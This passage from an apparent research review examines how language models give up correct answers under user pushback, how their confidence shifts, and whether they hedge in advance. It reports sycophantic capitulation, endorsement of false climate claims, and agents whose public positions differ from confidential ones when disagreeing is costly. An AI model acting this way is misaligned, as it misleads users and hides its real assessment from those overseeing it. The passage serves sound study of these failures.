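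These figures count every first answer, right or wrong. For the research questions, Kim and colleagues also counted correct and wrong answers separately. After four pushbacks, the OpenAI models had abandoned 88% to 98% of their correct answers and 68% to 87% of their wrong ones. For GPT-5, the rates were 88.4% and 68.4%. If models mostly gave way when their answers were weak, they should have abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones. Of the ten models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

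Answers of "maybe" could account for part of this pattern. Kim and colleagues noticed that OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, which they describe as hedging. It is hard to argue a model out of a "maybe", so if the models chose it wrongly on many questions, their wrong answers would look unusually firm. Choosing "maybe" to avoid an argument would also be close to strategic hedging. But "maybe" was a permitted answer, appropriate when a study is inconclusive, and the models gave all their first answers under the same conditions, before any pushback. The experiment therefore cannot show that they chose "maybe" because they expected an objection.

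There are two other reasons for caution about the medical figures. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the models tested, also wrote the pushbacks and judged whether each answer had changed. The follow-up turns also included an instruction to be "consistent", and models might give way even more often without it.

Users can challenge an answer without objecting to it, as when a patient asks about one possible diagnosis after another. Guo, Yan and colleagues simulated this in *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026), using 17 models and three sets of medical questions. A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. On each later turn, it saw another wrong option and could keep its answer or switch. A small risk of switching adds up over such a conversation. A model with a 10% chance of going wrong at each of three steps would finish with the right answer only 73% of the time.

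On each set of questions, at least 14 of the 17 models finished with lower accuracy than when they saw all the options at once. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points on difficult published cases, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5.2 also gave up half of its correct answers when someone asked whether it was sure. The subjects and formats differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that doubt from the user can make a model give up correct answers more often than a new wrong option does.

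GPT-5.2 did much worse when the right response was "none of the above", with its accuracy on the same cases falling by 29.5 points over the conversation. When models in general abandoned "none of the above", they adopted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate.

The most recent of these studies is a climate report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged 15 models on questions they had answered correctly, starting with simple disagreement and moving on to claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave up correct answers, and some eventually endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by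 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all correct answers. If the changes account for the whole fall in accuracy, the first disagreement lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 points. That is a large drop for an objection that offered no evidence, and the fabricated evidence that came later added comparatively little to it.

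### Following the habit through training

All the newer models above are finished assistants, so it is hard to tell at which stage of training they learned to give up correct answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages) from the OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model. For OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, they could test separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release.

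They begin with a problem in ordinary capitulation rates. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the user's claim influences the model, but also on how firmly the model held the answer to begin with. To separate the two, they gave each model multiple-choice questions and read the probability it assigned to each option. The "gap" is how far the model's own answer $a$ is ahead of the option $x$ that the user suggests:

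$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(a) - \log p_0(x)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model's probability before anyone suggests anything. The "push" is how much of this lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

where $\text{gap}_s$ is the lead after the suggestion. (This gap is unrelated to the confidence gap. It compares two answers, and says nothing about the confidence that the model states.)

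Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and a wrong answer 0.05. The gap between them is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The user then suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.30. The gap has shrunk by 2.2, to 0.7, but the model keeps its answer. A second model that started with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 would have a gap of only 0.5, so the same shift would change its answer. Anyone who counted only changed answers would call the first model resistant, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

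This is roughly what happens in real training. Post-training, which covers supervised fine-tuning and everything after it, made the models' typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. When a suggestion came in the same message as the question, post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models. The suggestion pushed them no less, but their answers were harder to dislodge, whether right or wrong.

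The base models were already swayed more by a claim from a professor than by one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons across five lineages and four datasets, and the difference went in the same direction in the finished model as in its base in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to claims in a prompt therefore appears to come from pretraining. Part of it may be little more than repetition, since merely mentioning that "B" was one of the options made the models more likely to answer B.

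Objecting after an answer, with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," had a very different effect. Yao and colleagues divided each model's correct answers into five equal groups, from least to most firmly held. The three base models that gave usable replies mostly kept their answers. They dropped at most 20% in every group, except for Qwen2.5's two least firm groups, and almost none of their firmest answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up more than its base did at every level of firmness. The released models dropped over half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

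Models gave up correct answers even more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is X" with a wrong option, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence had changed only 12% to 52% of their answers when it came with the question. This fits the reversal that Gupta and colleagues found in two of their three models, which also gave way more readily after they had answered. Most of the post-trained models were no longer much less likely to give up an answer they held firmly.

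| Lineage | Firmest answers the base model gave up to a named alternative | Firmest answers given up after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | No usable replies | All |
| Mistral | Almost none | Nearly all |
| Llama-3.1 | About half | Nearly all |
| Tülu-3 | About half (same base as Llama-3.1) | Between a third and three quarters |
| Qwen2.5 | More than the released model | About a quarter |

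Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than learning from evidence. A model that treated the user's view as evidence would give up doubtful answers more readily than firm ones. Qwen2.5's released model did this, giving up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, so post-training does not always produce compliance.

The base models' steadiness is harder to interpret when the user challenges an answer without suggesting another. The model's own answer is then the only option that either side has singled out, and these models favour options that the text has mentioned. A base model may therefore repeat its answer without defending it. The base models were also less steady on a dataset of two-option questions, perhaps because rejecting one option there amounts to naming the other. Neither point explains why post-trained models drop answers so much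 more often, but both make the base models' steadiness weaker evidence of conviction.

### How much blame does feedback training deserve?

Preference training cannot be the only source of the habit, because the habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the preceding stage. Tülu-3 gave up correct answers under a bare challenge most often at that earlier stage, and preference training then reduced the rate. But in OLMo-2, preference training increased the rate, which rose again by release.

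This is less surprising given Shapira and colleagues' theorem that preference training strengthens agreement only when agreeing replies tend to receive more reward. Comparisons that usually favour standing by a correct answer should therefore make a model firmer. Both lineages used direct preference optimisation, one of the methods that skip the reward model, so the content of the comparisons may matter more here than the method. Yao and colleagues did not vary that content, and they say they cannot tell which part of a training recipe produces which behaviour.

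The example dialogues used in supervised fine-tuning could teach assistants to give up correct answers. People often object because an answer is wrong, and a helpful reply then apologises and corrects it. A model that imitates enough of these exchanges could learn to change its answer whenever someone objects, even if the answer was right. Feedback might also contribute indirectly, because developers sometimes use other assistants to write the example replies, and those assistants may have learned to give way from their own preference training. Testing either idea would require training the same base model on examples with and without such concessions.

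Not all other studies support this account. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge. They also cite Blank and colleagues, who found that capitulation grows mainly during preference training. The studies differ in how they set up conversations with base models, which were never trained to converse, and this could explain some of the conflict. In their own conversations, Yao and colleagues used models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter without reasoning first. Larger assistants that reason at length might have acquired the habit differently.

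The case that feedback training causes this habit is therefore weaker than the early studies made it seem, but there is still evidence for it. Sharma and colleagues showed that preferences can reward agreement, and OLMo-2 became more compliant when developers trained it on preferences. But finding the habit in a finished assistant does not show that feedback caused it. The same is true of hedging in advance, and the most useful way to test whether feedback causes that is to compare the finished assistant with the checkpoint just before preference training.

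An assistant that backs down easily may have less reason to hedge in advance, because objections cause it little trouble. One that keeps its answer risks a longer argument and perhaps a worse rating, so it could gain more from softening that answer at the start. Researchers who look for strategic hedging only in the models that back down most easily might therefore miss it.

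## What happens to confidence after a user objects?

An objection can change an assistant's confidence even if it doesn't change the answer. Some change is often right, because the user may know something the assistant does not. To tell whether an assistant's confidence changed too much, researchers need to know how much it should have changed.

### How much an objection should count

Bayes' rule settles this if we know how reliable the objector is. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 0.80 confident in the first. A source that is right 70% of the time then picks the second. If the first answer is right, the source had a 30% chance of picking the second. If the second is right, it had a 70% chance. The model's confidence in its first answer should become

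$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

The model should lower its confidence but keep its answer. It should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If the source had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. The warranted fall (0.17) is larger than the warranted rise (0.10), so a model that moves further after disagreement than after agreement is not necessarily oversensitive to criticism.

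Users do not usually announce their accuracy, and a bare challenge does not name another answer. What matters then is how much more often the user objects to wrong answers than to right ones. If the user objects to a share $w$ of wrong answers and a share $r$ of right ones, the model's confidence should move from $p$ to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{w}$$

| Right answers the user objects to ($r$) | Wrong answers the user objects to ($w$) | Confidence after an objection, starting from 0.80 |
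|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.89 |

If a user objects equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection gives the model no information about whether its answer is right, so its confidence should not change, however forceful the objection. When a misconception is popular, an objection can even be a sign that the answer is right.

An assistant rarely has values for $r$ or $w$. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by taking all the probabilities from the model. They prompt it for the probability of an outcome, the probability of a piece of evidence with and without that outcome, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. If the other probabilities are right, Bayes' rule determines the last one. They also prompt for that last probability when nobody has given an opinion, when an unnamed third party has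 predicted the outcome, and when the user has predicted it.

Suppose a model answers 0.60 when given no opinion, 0.66 when given a stranger's opinion, and 0.75 when the same opinion is the user's. The first increase, of 0.06, could be a reasonable response to another person's view. The further 0.09 comes only from the opinion being the user's, and Atwell and colleagues count it as sycophancy. They found such extra shifts when models forecast how conversations would end and when models judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The comparison is fair only if the user is no better informed than a stranger, which is doubtful when users describe their own circumstances. The opinions also came with the question, so the models had no earlier answer to defend.

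### Seeing its own answer makes a model surer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* that a model's earlier answer makes a large difference to its confidence after an objection. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, and they measured its held confidence by rescaling the probabilities of the two options. A second prompt repeated the question and reported another language model's advice, along with that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

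They also varied whether the second prompt showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". A language model's only record of an exchange is its prompt, so when the answer was hidden, the model had no record of what it had chosen. Researchers could not do the same with people, because people remember their answers.

The researchers then compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the Bayesian figure. In the table, a negative number means the model was less confident than it should have been.

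| Adviser | Gemma 3 12B, answer hidden | Gemma 3 12B, answer shown | GPT-4o, answer hidden | GPT-4o, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.15 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

When its own answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have when the adviser disagreed, but raised it only 1.1 times as much as it should have when the adviser agreed. Showing Gemma its answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new evidence. With the answer visible, disagreement still counted about twice as much as it should have after the researchers subtracted this increase.

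The worked example shows how a model can overreact to criticism and still finish slightly too confident. If a model's confidence is 0.80 and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees with its answer, its confidence should fall by 0.17, to 0.63. With its answer hidden, its confidence falls 2.6 times as far, to about 0.37. With its answer visible, its confidence gets a boost of 0.21 but drops by twice 0.17, ending at about 0.67. This applies average figures to a single case, but it reproduces the pattern in the table. Gemma's confidence in the visible condition was therefore nearly correct because two errors happened to cancel. In GPT-4o they did not cancel, because the boost was smaller and the reaction to disagreement was stronger.

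In an ordinary chat, the assistant's earlier reply stays in the conversation, so the visible condition is the relevant one. Gemma's −0.30 is a poor guide to that situation. GPT-4o's −0.25 is more worrying. Even with its first answer visible, GPT-4o changed its answer in 84% of cases when the adviser disagreed, compared with 39% for Gemma.

The two ratios exaggerate how unequally Gemma treats agreement and disagreement. A model at 0.80 confidence can gain at most 0.20, so agreement could never raise its confidence by 2.6 times the warranted 0.10. If Gemma gave agreement the same extra weight as disagreement, measured in log-odds, its confidence in this example would rise by about 1.6 times the warranted amount. The observed ratio of 1.1 is well below that, so Gemma probably does give disagreement more weight than agreement.

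Gemma also reacted to advisers who were right only 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing, so a model should ignore them. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold rose to 0.92 and 0.96, when it should have been 0.60 and 0.70. Above these thresholds, Gemma's likelihood of switching dropped sharply.

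When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the visible answer with an obviously wrong one, Gemma usually changed it, so it was not simply copying. The boost from a visible answer also persisted when the questions were about invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. But Gemma stopped favouring the visible answer when the prompt attributed it to another model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar "ownership bias" in six open models, which gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be right improved calibration.

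It is unclear whether feedback training causes the overreaction to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it might, but they did not compare models with and without such training. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain the results well, since a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement. The advice also came from another model, so Gemma had no user to please.

### High confidence in the replacement answer

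Kumaran's team tracked the model's confidence in its first answer even after the model had dropped that answer. A user sees only the confidence attached to the current answer, which can be high right after a change of mind. With two options, a confidence of 0.37 in the first answer means a confidence of 0.63 in the second, so the same result would look like a collapse in confidence to someone tracking the first answer and like fairly high confidence to someone tracking the second.

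Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tracked the current answer. They defined a calibration error for each turn $T$ of a conversation, called ECE@T:

$$\text{ECE@}T = \sum_{k} \frac{n_{Tk}}{n_T}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_{Tk} - \text{confidence}_{Tk}\bigr|$$

This is expected calibration error computed over only the $n_T$ answers given at turn $T$, of which $n_{Tk}$ fall in confidence bin $k$. The researchers asked three small open models factual questions and then sent a message using one of several persuasive strategies. The table gives the errors for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, before and after the first such message. MTCal is the researchers' own method.

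| Questions | Probability of the answer's words | Stated confidence | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.4 → 26.4 | 22.0 → 41.7 | 5.0 → 2.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 7.3 → 21.6 | 15.1 → 32.1 | 5.4 → 6.4 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 24.1 → 35.0 | 41.7 → 51.1 | 5.2 → 6.1 |

The error based on answer probability rose by 10 to 20 points, and the model erred towards overconfidence. This error can increase without confidence rising. Persuasion turned many more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so accuracy fell, and confidence did not fall with it. Confidence did rise in some conversations, and in nearly a quarter of those the model had just changed a right answer to a wrong one.

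Averaged over all the existing methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, the error rose by 10.1 points for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 2.9 for Gemma 2 9B, so Llama's results may not be typical of other models. The researchers stopped each conversation once the model changed its answer, so later turns include only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then. This makes errors in later turns hard to compare with those in the second.

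MTCal adds a probe to the language model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Zhang and colleagues group the answers at each turn by the probability of their words, then train the probe to predict each group's accuracy rather than the usual right-or-wrong label for each answer. If 40% of the second-turn answers in a group are right, the probe learns to output about 0.4 for each. It can therefore learn that a high answer probability is a weaker sign of correctness after an objection than before one. A version trained on one set of questions worked almost as well on the other sets.

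MTCal would help an operator decide which answers to trust, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide. Like other probes, it estimates accuracy, which may differ from the model's confidence.

The same researchers use MTCal's estimates to choose the model's words, in a method called ConfChat. For each of the most probable next tokens, they combine the model's probability $\hat p$ with the estimated confidence $c$:

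$$s = \lambda \hat p + (1-\lambda)c$$

After the first turn, ConfChat adds a token's score from the first turn to its current score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a user objects that the first Tour de France was in 1905. The model then gives "1905" a probability of 0.6 and an estimated confidence of 0.2, for a score of 0.40. It gives "1903" a probability of 0.3 and an estimated confidence of 0.8, for a score of 0.55. If "1903" scored 0.85 in the first turn, its total is 1.40, and the model keeps "1903" as its answer.

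ConfChat kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable over several rounds of persuasion. It did better than either telling the model to be wary of users' claims or adding a confidence score to the conversation. It is slow because it estimates confidence for several candidates at every token. Its sum also gives the first answer an advantage, which could make an assistant slower to accept a correction when the user is right.

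### Four signals in one conversation

Tran changed only the user's second message in each conversation and found that a single message can raise one measure of confidence while lowering another. Each message was a speech act, such as asking again, agreeing or saying the answer was wrong, and could also include a right or wrong answer. Including an answer had the largest effect on the model's own answers. On 200 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 12 wrong answers after a challenge that gave no answer, and 65 after one that gave the right answer.

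The effects on confidence were less consistent. The table shows the average change in each signal on the same questions. Tran trained the probe on first answers and then left it unchanged.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Probability of the answer's words | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
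| Objects and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and names the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell after all four messages. It fell by 0.17 after an objection and by 0.10 after agreement, so a researcher who tested only objections might have attributed the whole 0.17 to pushback. Tran links the decline to the number of turns, but that can't fully explain it, because the shorter request "Again, briefly" also added a turn and lowered stated confidence by only 0.01. The exact wording of a message apparently matters even when the user isn't objecting.

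The decline was also mostly confined to one model. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after all four messages on every dataset, which happened in no other model family that gave usable ratings. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages. Even the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 stated slightly higher confidence when the user agreed.

P(True) gave more sensible results on Qwen2.5-7B. It hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed, but fell when the user proposed a wrong answer. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the fall averaged about 0.85. Since P(True) cannot exceed 1, it must have averaged about 0.15 or less for the new answers, which means the model generally rated them as probably false when asked to check them. This suggests, at least on this measure, that the model switched without being persuaded.

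The probe is harder to interpret because its estimate rose both when the model adopted the right answer and when it repeated a wrong one, so the estimate seems to follow whichever answer the model keeps. On questions not used to train the probe, the rise for repeated errors persisted in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B but not consistently in the other four models tested. A rise in a probe's estimate after an objection is therefore weak evidence that the model has good reason to stand firm.

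Whether calibration improves or worsens after an objection can depend on the set-up. When the user named a wrong answer, Tran found that the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on TriviaQA fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Zhang and colleagues found that the same model's calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.44 to 0.58 after persuasion. The two studies used different messages and different ways of asking for confidence. Tran's result is not much of an improvement, because average stated confidence was about 0.3 below accuracy both before and after the objection.

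These patterns are exploratory, because the comparison of the four signals came from looking at the data afterwards. Before running the study, Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion and the probe's estimate would not, but stated confidence fell. Tran also predicted that the probe would be better than stated confidence at identifying right answers after persuasion, but the result was inconclusive.

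### Repeated persuasion

A longer argument might reduce confidence gradually. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six models over up to four rounds, using yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hateful language. After each round, they asked the question again in a separate prompt and kept the reply out of the conversation so that it could not influence later rounds.

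In one version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Models that started with lower ratings were more likely to change their answers. In conversations where the model changed its answer, its rating started at an average of 4.2 and fell each round until the change. The rating stayed high in conversations where the model kept its answer. A falling rating could warn that a model is about to change its answer, but some models changed almost at once, leaving little time for a warning. Llama 3.2 3B made 82.5% of its changes after the first persuasive message.

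Asking models to rate their confidence also made them easier to persuade, on average, in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini became considerably easier to persuade, whereas Mistral 7B became much harder to persuade on general facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence level may expose hidden doubts, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, researchers who ask for confidence ratings during an argument may change the behaviour they want to measure.

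Other models change their answers but keep nearly the same confidence ratings. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text on spatial and physical reasoning. A model could abandon a correct answer after three identical assertions, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 under any condition. A user relying on the rating alone would not have known that the model had changed its answer.

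A critical tone does not reliably lower stated confidence either. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, short remarks placed before the question raised the stated confidence of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whether the remarks were critical, approving or irrelevant.

### Debates and accumulating clues

Models can become more confident under sustained opposition if their task is to win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models argued assigned sides of policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9 to 83.3. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished with bets of at least 75, although only one could win.

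The bets rose even when a model debated a copy of itself and the prompt stated that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average bet in these debates started at 50.0 and ended at 57.1. Each model could see its own speeches, so the boost that Kumaran's team found may have contributed to the rise. The prompts also told the models to argue for their side, which is very different from helping a user, and the models were betting on whether they would win the debate, not on whether the claim was true.

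In one variation relevant to strategic hedging, copies of the same model debated each other and each side could see the other's bets. The average bet still rose from 63.5 to 74.2, even though the opponent was certain to disagree. When bets were private, the average rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Showing confidence to an opponent therefore had little effect on it, though a model trying to avoid an argument with a user might behave differently.

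In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence rises, as it should, when a conversation brings useful information. (They are not the group that developed MTCal.) The models guessed a secret object or city from clues given one at a time. To separate the effect of a clue from that of an extra turn, the researchers sometimes replaced the latest clue with an exchange that added no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes."

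The empty exchange should have left confidence unchanged, but in the city game it raised Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) from 52% to 67%. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) from 74% to 85%, a slightly larger increase than a real clue produced. Stated confidence moved erratically. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 9 points after a real clue in the same game.

The researchers had more success when they instead asked whether the clues so far were sufficient to establish the answer as the only possible one. Llama 3.1 70B's probability of "yes" fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange and rose to 28% after a real clue. This measure, P(Sufficient), suits guessing games, where a model can be right by luck before the clues rule out the alternatives. It is less clear what would count as sufficient when a model answers from memory and a user simply says it is wrong.

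### Which measures fall and which rise

Whether confidence rises or falls after a user objects depends on the measure, the model and the answer that the confidence refers to.

| What researchers measured | Change after opposition |
|---|---|
| Probability of the first answer | Falls, often by more than the objection warrants |
| Probability of the current answer's words | Rises slightly on average in Qwen2.5-7B, and is often too high after a change of answer |
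| P(True) for the current answer | Falls sharply in Qwen2.5-7B when it adopts a wrong answer |
| Stated confidence | Falls in Qwen2.5-7B, rises in Phi-4, and hardly moves in the image models |
| Stated chance of winning a debate | Rises |

A fall in stated confidence is also not evidence of strategic hedging if held confidence fell too. Tran's averages for Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough check. Subtracting the change in a measure of held confidence from the change in stated confidence gives the change in the confidence gap.

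| User's second message | Change in gap, using answer probability | Change in gap, using P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Objects and names the right answer | −0.24 | −0.15 |

If the model were understating its confidence to placate critics, the gap should have become more negative after an objection than after agreement. It did not when measured with answer probability. When measured with P(True), it became slightly more negative if the user supplied the right answer, but moved towards overstatement if the user supplied a wrong one. So even in the model whose stated confidence fell most consistently, there is no consistent sign across the two measures that objections made it understate its confidence.

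## Do assistants hedge before anyone has objected?

If an assistant hedges because it expects pushback, the hedging would appear in its first answer, before the user has objected. A direct test would ask a model the same question in conversations where an objection is more or less likely, and measure both the confidence it states and the confidence it actually has. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments vary the penalty for a wrong answer, the audience for a statement or the kind of answer praised in the prompt.

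### Experiments that come close

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the cost of being wrong. Their prompts offered 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 therefore calls for at least 50% confidence, and a penalty of 100 for about 99%.

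The models' stated confidence and decisions hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and they kept answering almost every question. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.89 at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 0.91.

A larger penalty does not make a mistake more likely, so an honest model's stated confidence should stay the same. The result counts against the idea that models lower their stated confidence whenever the stakes rise. It is weaker evidence about strategic hedging, because the penalty depended only on whether the answer was wrong, and stating 0.6 instead of 0.9 would not have reduced it.

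Prasad and Nguyen staged debates in which models placed their first bets before reading any of the opponent's arguments. These bets did not differ significantly when the opponent could see them. But every debate had an opponent, so the experiment did not test whether the likelihood of opposition affects the bets, and debaters also have little to gain from looking modest.

Social pressure had a much larger effect in role-play. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had two agents discuss a decision, such as whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. Before each public message, they asked the agent writing it for a confidential response that the other agent would never see. With no further background, the studied agent's public and confidential positions differed 2.8% of the time, compared with 39.9% when the background gave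 that agent something to lose by disagreeing openly. Background that supported the agent's own view had no such effect, so the extra text alone cannot explain the increase.

In one version, any negative consequences for the agent would come later, because it expected to depend on the other party or be evaluated by it. Public and confidential positions differed 91% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% for GPT-5.4, but only 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and never for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

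This is the best evidence that some models adjust what they say to consequences that have not happened yet. However, the agents changed sides instead of softening their own position. When surveyed at each turn, the models that changed most also gave more sceptical answers confidentially than publicly, including on how sure they were. They apparently overstated their support for the other party's view, which is closer to sycophancy than to hedging. The prompts also described the negative consequences of disagreeing, and a model playing an ambitious employee may simply portray what such a person would do. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential responses as the model's real beliefs, so these responses cannot be used to measure how confident the model actually was.

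Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with prompts that praised either caution or competence, and counted how often it hedged. The model hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of runs when the prompt praised caution and in 4.2% when the prompt praised competence. With 24 runs in each condition, that is three or four hedged replies against one, which is too few to establish a difference. Praising caution is also close to asking for hedges, which a user who merely seems likely to object has not done.

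### Softer wording towards particular users

Users are especially likely to object when an assistant contradicts them, and assistants soften such corrections. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), whose title refers to pushback from the model, found that replies to users' factual errors often corrected the error indirectly or mixed the correction with affirmation. The researchers then showed some of these replies to English, German and Chinese speakers, and most forms of correction did not reliably convey that the original statement was wrong.

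An indirect correction may affect the reader the same way a hedge does. But a model can be certain that the user is wrong and only imply it, so indirectness does not measure stated confidence. The experiment also did not compare users who were more or less likely to object, and ordinary politeness could produce the same wording.

*OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants used more deferential and hedging expressions when they had access to memories of the user. This evidence is rough because it comes from word clouds. The change was similar for users with very different backgrounds and interests, so there is no sign that the assistants hedged more with the users most likely to argue.

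Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and others in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user sounded anxious or the situation was severe. So a user's tone can change how a model communicates uncertainty before the user objects, though in this study the models said less about it.

In conversations between two models, hedging can depend on the partner's training. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) compared partners built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base. Replies were about 18 percentage points more likely to contain hedges when the partner had been trained for reasoning. The replying model may have adjusted to the partner's likely response, but it may equally have copied a tentative style from the partner's message. In a similar comparison, a Qwen-based model hedged about equally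 often with every partner, though the method for detecting its hedges was unreliable.

### Understatement on easy questions

Models understate their chance of being right on some questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on average, with 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy. But on two of the easier sets, which covered science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident.

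Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect. They have long observed it in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could vary while keeping the task the same. They give the model a person's sex and current age, and it guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability.

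| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | True probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise, which can produce it even when no one objects or is listening. If stated confidence only loosely follows the true probability, it varies less than the true probability does, and ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A straight line through the two rows of the table puts stated confidence at about 29% plus 0.56 times the true probability, so the models overstate anything less likely than about 66% and understate anything more likely.

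Differences between models support this explanation. For the five reasoning models, the average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, and the hard–easy effect was small. For the other six, the correlation was 0.48 and the effect was over four times as large.

Strategic hedging also doesn't explain why assistants understate their confidence on easy questions. Users probably object least to easy answers, except where there is a popular misconception, so an assistant that hedged to avoid objections should hedge least when giving them.

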